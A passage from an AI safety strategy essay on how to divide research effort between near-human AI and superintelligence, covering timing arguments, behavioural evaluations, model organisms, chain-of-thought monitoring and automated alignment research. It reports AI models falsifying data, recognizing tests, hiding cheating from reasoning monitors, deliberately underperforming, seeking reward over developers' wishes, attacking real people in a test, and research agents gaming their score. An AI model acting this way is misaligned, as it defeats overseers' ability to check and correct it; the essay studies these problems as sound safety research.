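*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* has more recent estimates, from February 2026. Its 59 respondents gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The published results do not break the estimates down by field, and commenters complained that the organizers had mostly invited people from one intellectual circle. Surveyors can also miss theorists, as when nobody from MIRI took part in the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024).

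Even a strong link between people's fields and their risk estimates would not prove bias, because people may choose a field based on their estimate. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* also cites a formal result by Little (2025) that applies when an observer has only a proxy for people's motives, such as their jobs, and does not know their prior beliefs. The observer then cannot rule out that an unbiased reasoner with different priors would have reached the same conclusions. A funder therefore learns little about bias from where someone works and has to look at how they arrived at their estimate.

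### Tractability is a good reason to choose a project

Another reviewer concluded that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". This is a good reply as far as the choice of work goes. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far more dangerous can spend half their budget on early systems without contradicting themselves, if they think the returns there are high enough. Shlegeris defends control partly on these grounds, calling it a tractable way to make the situation safer but not a complete plan.

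Work on easy problems can also lead to progress on hard ones. A commenter on Wentworth's essay quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who pointed out in 2017 that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Another commenter agreed that working this way is often good for early-stage science and thought the approach would eventually solve alignment, but probably not before someone builds superintelligence.

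Tractability also depends on who is choosing. A researcher should consider their own skills, but a funder can hire other people and should ask what the best available person could do.

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate importance and tractability separately, then multiplied the ratings. Eight areas, including eliciting latent knowledge, scored high on importance but low on tractability, so experts can consider a problem important without seeing an easy way to make progress on it. The ratings are weak evidence about superintelligence because some areas had only three raters, respondents rated areas they knew, and the survey counted harms that caused as few as 100 deaths.

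### A checking procedure

Anyone who makes or judges an allocation can check the risk estimate behind it in four steps.

1. Estimate the risk at each stage before listing projects. A grantmaker should write down both numbers before reading any applications, and only then estimate returns. It helps to do this twice, asking first what must go wrong for a catastrophe and then what must go right to avoid one. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six steps to disaster and got about 5%, while Soares listed conditions for success and got a risk above 90%. They disagree about much more than framing, but if one person's two answers are far apart, the estimate needs more work.

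2. Name the failure. Write down who makes the mistake, at which stage, and when the harm comes. Then divide the total among the failures. Someone who says 10% and finds that successful scheming by early AI accounts for all of it has left nothing for slop or for superintelligence. Wording matters a great deal here. One of Bensinger's respondents gave 50% for a drastically worse future caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted, but said that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer was more like 15%. A commenter on *Community polls on alignment controversies II* said that his answers could run from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

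3. Ask someone from the other camp to restate the view until the person who holds it accepts the restatement, and then swap roles. People rarely do this unprompted. In a study of political beliefs by Taber and Lodge, the most committed and knowledgeable participants had six or more dismissive thoughts about each opposing argument and about half a thought in its favour, despite instructions to be objective. The other person should be a real critic, since a friendly colleague may share the same assumptions.

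4. Write down what would change the estimate, in both directions, before the evidence arrives. Wentworth has said that if slop and scheming both stay at roughly today's levels, slop will be the bigger barrier to aligning superintelligence with AI's help. He should therefore worry more about scheming if it grows much faster than slop as models improve. Someone who expects most of the risk from early scheming could agree to lower that estimate if AI systems did most of a laboratory's research for a year and thorough audits found no sabotage. For slop, experimenters could plant errors in AI-written alignment research and count how many the reviewers catch.

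## Deciding which work must be done now and which can wait for better AI

Estimates of risk and returns can help people decide how much total effort to give each stage, but not when to do the work. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from superintelligence might still spend this year's budget on early systems, if later researchers will know more and have better AI to help them. How much work can wait depends largely on the time gap between early transformative AI and superintelligence.

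### Ord on early and late effort

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that people see a threat more clearly when it is close. A researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway.

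Other kinds of work lose value if people delay them:

- If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction prevents more wasted work.
- Skills, political influence and well-run organizations bring benefits for longer if people acquire them early.
- Recruits bring in more recruits. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some work has serial depth, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, as when builders put up a skyscraper floor by floor.

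Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work to grow the field or set its direction could produce ten times as much value. He was least certain about serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He wanted some early technical research, mainly to learn which risks were credible and to attract money and people.

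These guesses assumed that human-level AI was probably 25 to 35 years away. According to a 2026 report by IFP, a US policy think tank, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now expect AI R&D to be fully automated by 2028. A simple model from the evaluation group METR predicts that AI will automate over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. Nearsightedness is therefore now a weak reason to postpone work on early systems, since researchers can already study similar ones. It is still a good reason to be wary of detailed work on superintelligence, because nobody knows how developers will build it.

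Ord is less sure that transformative AI will come soon. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median date for AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of scientific progress is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He told Robert Wiblin in an August 2026 interview that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He thinks it has about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project, such as a book, keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He suspects that AI safety specialists undervalue slow projects like founding research fields and training students, though governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival.

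### Cotton-Barratt on work that nobody can do later

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more direct research early. Each unit of work done now matters more if AI comes soon, because only people working now can make it safe. If AI comes later, many others will also have worked on the problem, and returns diminish as more work is done.

He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

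value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (R_L / R_S)

Here p is the chance of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and R is the total work it will ever receive. The median guesses of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable, even though that problem was much less likely to arise.

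A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work in future. It multiplies 0.22 by 3, the median guess for how much more work the later problem had already received, to get 0.66. This makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Individual guesses varied so much that, in the first model, combining everyone's lowest guesses gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to AI arriving soon.

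His reasoning also applies to stages of capability, though he was comparing arrival dates. The formula for dividing effort between the stages covers all the work each problem ever gets, and AI may do much of the work on superintelligence. Suppose the formula gives superintelligence 80% of the total, and people today have 100 units of effort. Without later help, they should spend 80 units on superintelligence. If AI will add 300 units during a long gap, superintelligence should get 320 of the 400 total units, so people today need to supply only 20. If the gap is short and AI adds only 50 units, they should supply 70.

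This example assumes that research done by AI is sound and can substitute for human research. If the AI's research is mostly the slop that Wentworth expects, 300 units could be worth very little.

### When a problem can be left to aligned superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the plan of aligning superintelligence first and leaving every other problem to it. They accept this for some problems. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand will help only until it does. They think people should start now if any of these conditions holds:

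- The problem arises before AI can solve it. Someone might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to restore the balance of power.
- People are setting precedents. Today's rules on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones countries build later, and the last significant space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years.
- The solution has long delays. Negotiating a treaty or training people can take years, and superintelligence may not speed this up much.
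- Agreement is possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but a winner would no longer have a reason to share.
- Early work would bring AI's help forward or improve it, for instance by collecting data or changing rules that stop officials from using advanced models.

The chance to set a precedent can pass, and some chances to reach an agreement come only once. This may justify acting before anyone has a complete solution, because a temporary agreement can leave the final decision to people who will have better advice later.

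These criteria cannot justify postponing the alignment of superintelligence until superintelligence arrives, because no aligned superintelligence will exist to do the work. People could leave it only to early transformative AI, which would need to be reliable and have enough time. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering. The forecast took about a week to produce and is highly uncertain, but it matches Cotton-Barratt's suspicion about uneven automation. If it is right, a laboratory could use up much of the time between early transformative AI and superintelligence before its safety researchers get comparable help.

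### Serial work is hard to postpone

Soares gives a toy model of this problem in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year chunks, but the other 100 are four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if researchers finish all the parallel work.

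AI could speed up the long chunks of work by working faster than people. To fit a 25-year chunk into a ten-year gap, it would have to work 2.5 times as fast. To fit the same chunk into a six-month gap, it would have to work 50 times as fast. Running more copies might not help. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

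Soares thinks more of the work in theory has to be done in sequence than in observing the behaviour of existing models. A new generation of researchers may have to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can see past its confusions. One commenter objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering often sped up in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem.

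Engineering-heavy projects are easier to postpone. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that someone whose project would take six months to a year could write a detailed proposal, leave it for AI agents and work on something else. In his moderate forecast, David Africa expects AI to handle open-ended machine-learning experiments by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle.

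### Greenblatt on the later uses of current models

A common argument for waiting is that today's models are much weaker than the ones that will be dangerous. Greenblatt thinks this is mostly right, but in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025) he gives two reasons why research on current models might still matter later.

Developers may be unable to make much stronger models while remaining confident that the models are not scheming. They would then have to rely on models like today's for monitoring stronger systems and for experiments. To test a method for detecting misalignment, for example, researchers might train one copy of a model to misbehave and compare it with an untouched copy. The comparison fails if the untouched copy is already scheming. Greenblatt expects the models developers can trust to become a lot more capable than current ones,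 but he is less confident of this if dangerous AI comes soon.

The other reason is that computing power for experiments may become the bottleneck when AI does most of the labour, and small models use less of it. Greenblatt imagines an experiment that takes a million passes through a large model, plus AI labour equivalent to another 1,000 passes to set up. Spending 10,000 passes on setup would make sense if the experiment could then use a model that needs a hundredth as much computing power. The total would fall from about a million large-model passes to the equivalent of about 20,000. In practice the smaller experiment would probably be less informative.

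This is a reason to favour reusable test beds, and methods that we have principled grounds to expect will work on stronger models. It is only a weak reason to produce a one-off score for a model that its developer will soon replace.

### Five cases under two gaps

The table assumes that early transformative AI is about two years away and that superintelligence follows either six months or ten years later. The total lead time before superintelligence is therefore about two and a half years or about twelve years.

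| Work | Main test | Gap of six months | Gap of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a current model | Does it inform a decision now, or have a later use? | Do it now, and make it reusable, since trusted models may improve little | Do what current decisions require and leave most of the rest until later models exist |
| Proof about idealized agents | How serial is the work? | Write down the definitions and open problems; a complete theory is unlikely in time | Start the serial conceptual work now and leave well-posed proofs to AI |
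| Verification system for a treaty | How long are the delays? | Start at once, but plan on a partial system | Start now, so that a full system is ready early in the gap |
| Trained cohort of researchers | Will they finish in time? | Retrain experienced people in months; new doctorates come too late | Fund doctorates and new research groups now |
| Method for supervising superintelligence | Can early AI do the work reliably? | Work on it now, because AI will have little time to help | Work now on ways to check AI's research and leave much of the full method until AI can help |

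A shorter gap between early transformative AI and superintelligence makes direct work on supervision more urgent, but it makes training people who might do that work less valuable. Expecting a short gap therefore favours only some of the items on the theorists' list.

Verification has the best-documented lead time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One verification scheme needs special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists research problems that still need significant progress. If only two and a half years remain, states would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence and the whistleblower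 programmes that Baker and colleagues include in their scheme. Satellite images can show data centres being built but reveal little about what the chips inside are computing.

Developers of verification methods also should not wait for a treaty. Harack and colleagues write that new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends starting early, particularly on mechanisms whose development steps must be done one after another.

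It is harder to decide whether the proof can wait. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that unfinished theory is worth pursuing because people can use it to direct AI researchers later. One critic guessed that short timelines still make such theory ten times less useful, and warned that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas. Another commenter pointed out that a laboratory's leaders, or the AI agents they defer to, would have to choose to pursue it. These are good reasons to use the time available, if it is short, to state the problem clearly and persuade others that it matters. A proof is relatively easy to hand over to AI because others can check it, but a judgement about which theorem would make a real system safer is much harder to check.

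Evidence about the length of the gap is weak. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Full automation might suddenly accelerate progress or merely sustain the current trend, and governments might lengthen the gap by slowing development.

Someone who thinks the two gaps in the table are equally likely should count a five-year project at no more than half its value, because it would finish in time only if the gap is long. They should discount it further if AI is likely to overtake the project before it finishes. Even at half its value, a doctoral programme that would be five times as useful as a short course, given enough time, is still the better choice.

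## Choosing empirical research on near-human models

Apart from control, there are four main kinds of empirical research on near-human models. Researchers test how models behave, plant flaws in models to see whether their methods can find them, study models' internal workings, and investigate how training produces motives. Control depends less on finding out whether a model is misaligned, because researchers working on control assume that it may be.

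Some empirical work does not need donors because companies need it to sell their products. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs. This work relies on optimistic assumptions, such as that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. The four kinds of research can help test these assumptions.

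### Behavioural evaluations

In a behavioural evaluation, testers put a model in a staged situation and count how often it does something its developer would not want, such as falsifying data or disabling a monitor. The results can help the developer decide whether to release the model and how much access to give it inside the company.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, used six such situations on a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its paper *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned in 41–51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Short deadlines are a wider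 problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time with models before release.

Evaluations can also miss rare failures. If testers see no bad behaviour in 300 runs, they can rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A model in wide use may complete millions of runs, so a lower rate could still produce many failures.

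### When models recognize a test

A misaligned model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This suspicion did not necessarily change its behaviour each time. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for such changes, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic says little or nothing about how those choices changed.

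When a model can tell that it is being tested, good behaviour is much weaker evidence of alignment than bad behaviour is of misalignment. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model would pass a test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 7%. If a misaligned model usually recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 18.5%, but a failure raises it to 71%.

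*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises developers against dismissing a failure on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software that others rely on. When the researchers replayed the situation in simulation, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

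Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Testers therefore need to know both whether a model has noticed the test and what it thinks the test rewards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, lists evaluations that still work on test-aware models as a priority.

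### Models with planted flaws

A new test is hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody knows what the right result would be. Researchers can instead train a model to have a particular flaw and see whether the test finds it. They call such a model a model organism. The results help developers decide which audit methods to rely on.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used model organisms to correct their own method for measuring reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically.

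The team changed what models believed about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. A false claim in the prompt would not have worked as well, because the models might have disbelieved it or recognized that they were being tested.

To check the method, they trained three versions of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In the first attempt, the documents described what one party wanted, such as a certain style of code. The models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party's wishes the documents described. One model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, and reasoned that the leadership would want to follow EU law.

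The researchers then wrote documents in which two parties wanted opposite things, made a second set with the preferences swapped, and compared copies of the model trained on each set. On short programming tasks, this comparison identified the right party for all three models. Without model organisms, the researchers might have applied the first method to other models and believed its results.

Model organisms can also show that existing methods are inadequate. In December 2025 UK AISI published an auditing game in which one team trained some models to deliberately underperform, and another tried ten methods to detect this. The second team could not reliably tell these models from honest ones.

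A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. If an audit method fails on model organisms, developers have good reason not to rely on it, but a method that succeeds on them could still miss scheming that develops on its own.

### Internal signals and written reasoning

Interpretability researchers measure the signals inside a model and try to work out what they represent. A developer could use this to learn whether a model behaves well for a bad reason. For example, Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which is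 evidence that it had been using the representation.

Researchers can mislabel a signal, or find one that predicts behaviour in one setting but not in another. Arb Research lists some setbacks at Google DeepMind. The company's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting internal signals into simpler parts, after getting negative results on practical tasks. Google DeepMind researchers also described difficulties in evaluating deception detectors. Researchers need examples they know are deceptive to measure a detector's accuracy, and a model's false statement may just be a mistake.

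A simpler method is to read what a model writes while it reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls this a unique opportunity to look for bad intentions.

Training can spoil that opportunity. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against applying strong training pressure directly to models' written reasoning.

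Avoiding such penalties may not be enough, because a model can learn that people read its reasoning. When Apollo Research asked Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". UK AISI says its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

### How training produces motives

Research on training could help developers prevent models from acquiring bad motives. It can help them decide which tasks to include, when to add safety training and whether to stop a run.

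Højmark and colleagues applied their method to an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run. In one experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish a task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

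| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while choices between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made o3 more sensitive to the grader specifically. Training on cheating can have a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

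These versions of o3 had no safety training, so we can't infer from the results how the released model would behave. The results also come mostly from coding, where companies do a lot of reinforcement learning and there are clear clues about what the grader checks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning for reward-seeking to develop, or the effect may depend on something specific to o3.

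We would expect some traits to spread even if graders never reward them directly. The Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution, gives the basic reason. If each round of training makes outputs more or less common in proportion to their scores, then

change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and score / average score

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs flatter the user. The grader ignores flattery, but the flattering outputs happen to be better in other ways and score 0.6 on average, while the rest average 0.5. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 and the average score is 0.52, so one round raises the share of flattering outputs to about 23%. If the difference in scores persists, the share reaches about 91% after 20 rounds.

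*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model trained with a common reinforcement learning method. Every run used the same reward function, which did not include the trait. The runs differed only in how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good outputs. The trait spread when it correlated with good outputs and declined when it correlated with bad ones.

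Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a company spreads 1,000 training updates evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced by 10 updates, while working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced by all 1,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough.

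If this is right, training on a wider range of situations, which is the usual way to correct a narrow bad habit, could make reward-seeking more common. It may also fail to remove existing reward-seeking, since a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an aligned model in each new situation.

The mathematics alone does not identify a model's motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a desire for reward, a set of habits and almost any long-term goal can all lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit training well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

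### Do the lessons carry over to superintelligence?

The main objection to this research is that superintelligence may be too different from near-human models for the findings to apply. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of technology. He argues that today's language models get most of their abilities, and much of their decent behaviour, from imitating human text. He thinks later systems will learn mainly by pursuing reward, with little imitation of people to restrain them. If he is right, researchers might learn little about the systems that matter most by studying language models.

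Language models have kept improving since Byrnes made this argument, which is some evidence that new technology isn't needed. But companies now use much more reinforcement learning to train them, so they may be becoming more like the reward-driven systems he worries about. That would make experiments on the later stages of training more relevant.

Wentworth thinks findings from near-human models might not apply to superintelligence, even if it is a larger version of today's reasoning models. He imagines a system whose written reasoning is as long as the records of a whole society. Nobody could read it all, and summarizing it accurately would be a hard research problem. Some of it would probably discuss deception even if the system were aligned. The reasoning might also have little to do with the system's effects, just as a charity can discuss poverty constantly and do little to reduce it.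 Monitoring that works on a few pages of reasoning could be useless for such a system.

Researchers who expect partial transfer accept that some results may not hold. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that evaluations of current models cannot show what the next generation will do, and Apollo has made such evaluations its second priority. It now mainly studies how trends such as longer tasks and greater situational awareness affect behaviour. Apollo's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) proposes working out which causes of scheming larger-scale training will weaken and which it will strengthen.

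This is a better reason to expect transfer than the behaviour of any one model. The Price equation, for instance, applies to any system that becomes more likely to repeat what scores well, including the kind Byrnes expects. But it describes only how traits spread under known conditions. To apply it to a superintelligence, researchers would need to know which traits the system could develop and how each affected its score. Both could change as the system discovered new options.

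The evidence for partial transfer is mixed. The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training supports it, because the later version went further in the same direction as the earlier one. Models from several companies also show signs of reasoning about graders, which suggests that the problem is not unique to o3. The failure to find the effect in Olmo counts against partial transfer. So does a 2025 research note from Apollo Research, which found that its tests for precursors of scheming had limited power to predict results on its tests for scheming.

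Results from training models to have good traits also vary between models. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the other models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

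All these comparisons are between near-human models or versions of them, so they can show that a finding is fragile but not that it will hold for superintelligence. If 70% of findings survived each new generation of models, about half would still hold after two generations, but only about 3% after ten. Someone who expects most of the risk within the next two generations could therefore fund a lot of this work while largely agreeing with Wentworth about superintelligence. Someone who expects most of the risk much later would need better reasons to fund it, such as evidence that a mechanism persists across generations, or a plan for AI to redo the research as models improve.

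Funders could learn more about transfer by asking researchers to predict results before the next models exist. For reward-seeking, researchers could write down how much they expect the gap between the two sets of documents to grow as a developer adds reinforcement learning, and what result would prove them wrong. They could then run the same experiment on new models from several developers, including the developer of Olmo.

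## Preparing alignment research to be automated

Findings about near-human models may not hold for later systems, and people may not have time to redo the research for each new generation of AI. Several AI companies plan to have AI redo it through automated alignment research, which is safety research done mostly by AI systems. Preparing for this automation is an attempt to raise q, the term in the equation for surviving superintelligence that stood for the chance that early AI produces sound safety research and developers use it.

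### The plan and its history

Versions of the plan differ in detail, but most have this sequence:

1. Researchers build an AI that can do useful alignment research, and check as well as they can that it is not scheming.
2. The AI does research whose results people can check, such as running experiments or looking for flaws in other models.
3. Researchers use the results to judge whether a slightly more capable successor is safe enough to use.
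4. The successor takes over more of the research and helps to judge the model after it.
5. Once AI is better than people at every part of the work, people hand over responsibility for it.

The steps between models have to be small, because each model must be able to help align its successor.

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, which is an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. He reasoned that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems and may not be able to solve alignment permanently, so he suggested this smaller goal. One commenter thought that getting good research out of early AI was about as important as solving alignment directly, and that the two goals overlap because working on alignment is a good way to learn how to automate it.

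OpenAI made this an official goal in July 2023, when it formed a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Leike told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he separated designing and running experiments from deciding what to research next. He expected machine learning in general to become good at experiments, but thought alignment teams would have to work out how to automate the decisions about what to research.

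The team broke up in May 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The most detailed case for the plan is Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, from April 2025. He uses Leike's term, alignment MVP, for an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage it even if they couldn't align superintelligence without help. This makes the MVP a sensible goal, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach it. Carlsmith thinks success depends on evaluation, dealing with scheming, and resources.

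Carlsmith sorts research by how people tell good work from bad. They judge some work by whether it raises a number, such as a benchmark score. In ordinary science, they can use experiments and mathematics to catch mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or a new theory of agency, they can do little except think and argue, which has a much weaker record of settling questions. Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He worries most about conceptual alignment research.

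His strategy is to automate experimental alignment research first, then use a large amount of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could exclude recent string theory results from a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce those results. If one way of working with the model succeeds, it may also help people judge alignment research that they could not have produced themselves.

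People can also judge research by the process behind it, much as they might trust a textbook because of its authors and reviewers. With AI, this means predicting how a model will behave on work that nobody can check. Researchers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the results to predict its behaviour on the hardest. But a scheming model could behave well on everything they can check.

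Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with scheming. The first AIs capable of alignment research may not scheme, researchers may detect and prevent scheming, or they may get sound work out of scheming AIs by checking all of it closely. He finds the last option frightening and would use it only long enough to build something better. This option also suits experimental research much better than conceptual research, because people can check experiments without trusting whoever ran them.

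The resources include time, computing power and staff. Data could also be scarce, because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on. Carlsmith therefore wants AI development to slow down even if automation succeeds.

He takes some comfort from commercial incentives, since companies also need to evaluate AI's work in biology, business and AI development. But a company can retry a training run after a mistake ruins it, while it may not get a second chance after a mistake in a safety assessment. Companies might also solve the evaluation problem too late, after they have built much more capable systems.

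In Wentworth's central scenario, people fail to notice that the AI's alignment research is wrong, and Carlsmith does not rule this out. They differ most on how much conceptual progress people need to make before automating that research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP requires no major conceptual advance, while Wentworth thinks people need a good theory to notice the AI's mistakes.

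### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic has tested how well current AI can do research when success is a number. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising a smarter AI. The agents had to train a stronger model using only labels from a weaker one, which were often wrong. The score was the performance gap recovered:

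gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the stronger model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has recovered 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000. The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different broad direction to explore, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas.

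The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so an agent could change one answer and see from the new score whether the change was right. Other agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a set of coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

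For the main result, they used a dataset of chat responses that was harder to exploit. They then tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved results by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough. Still, a method that closes most of the gap between two small models may do little for a large one.

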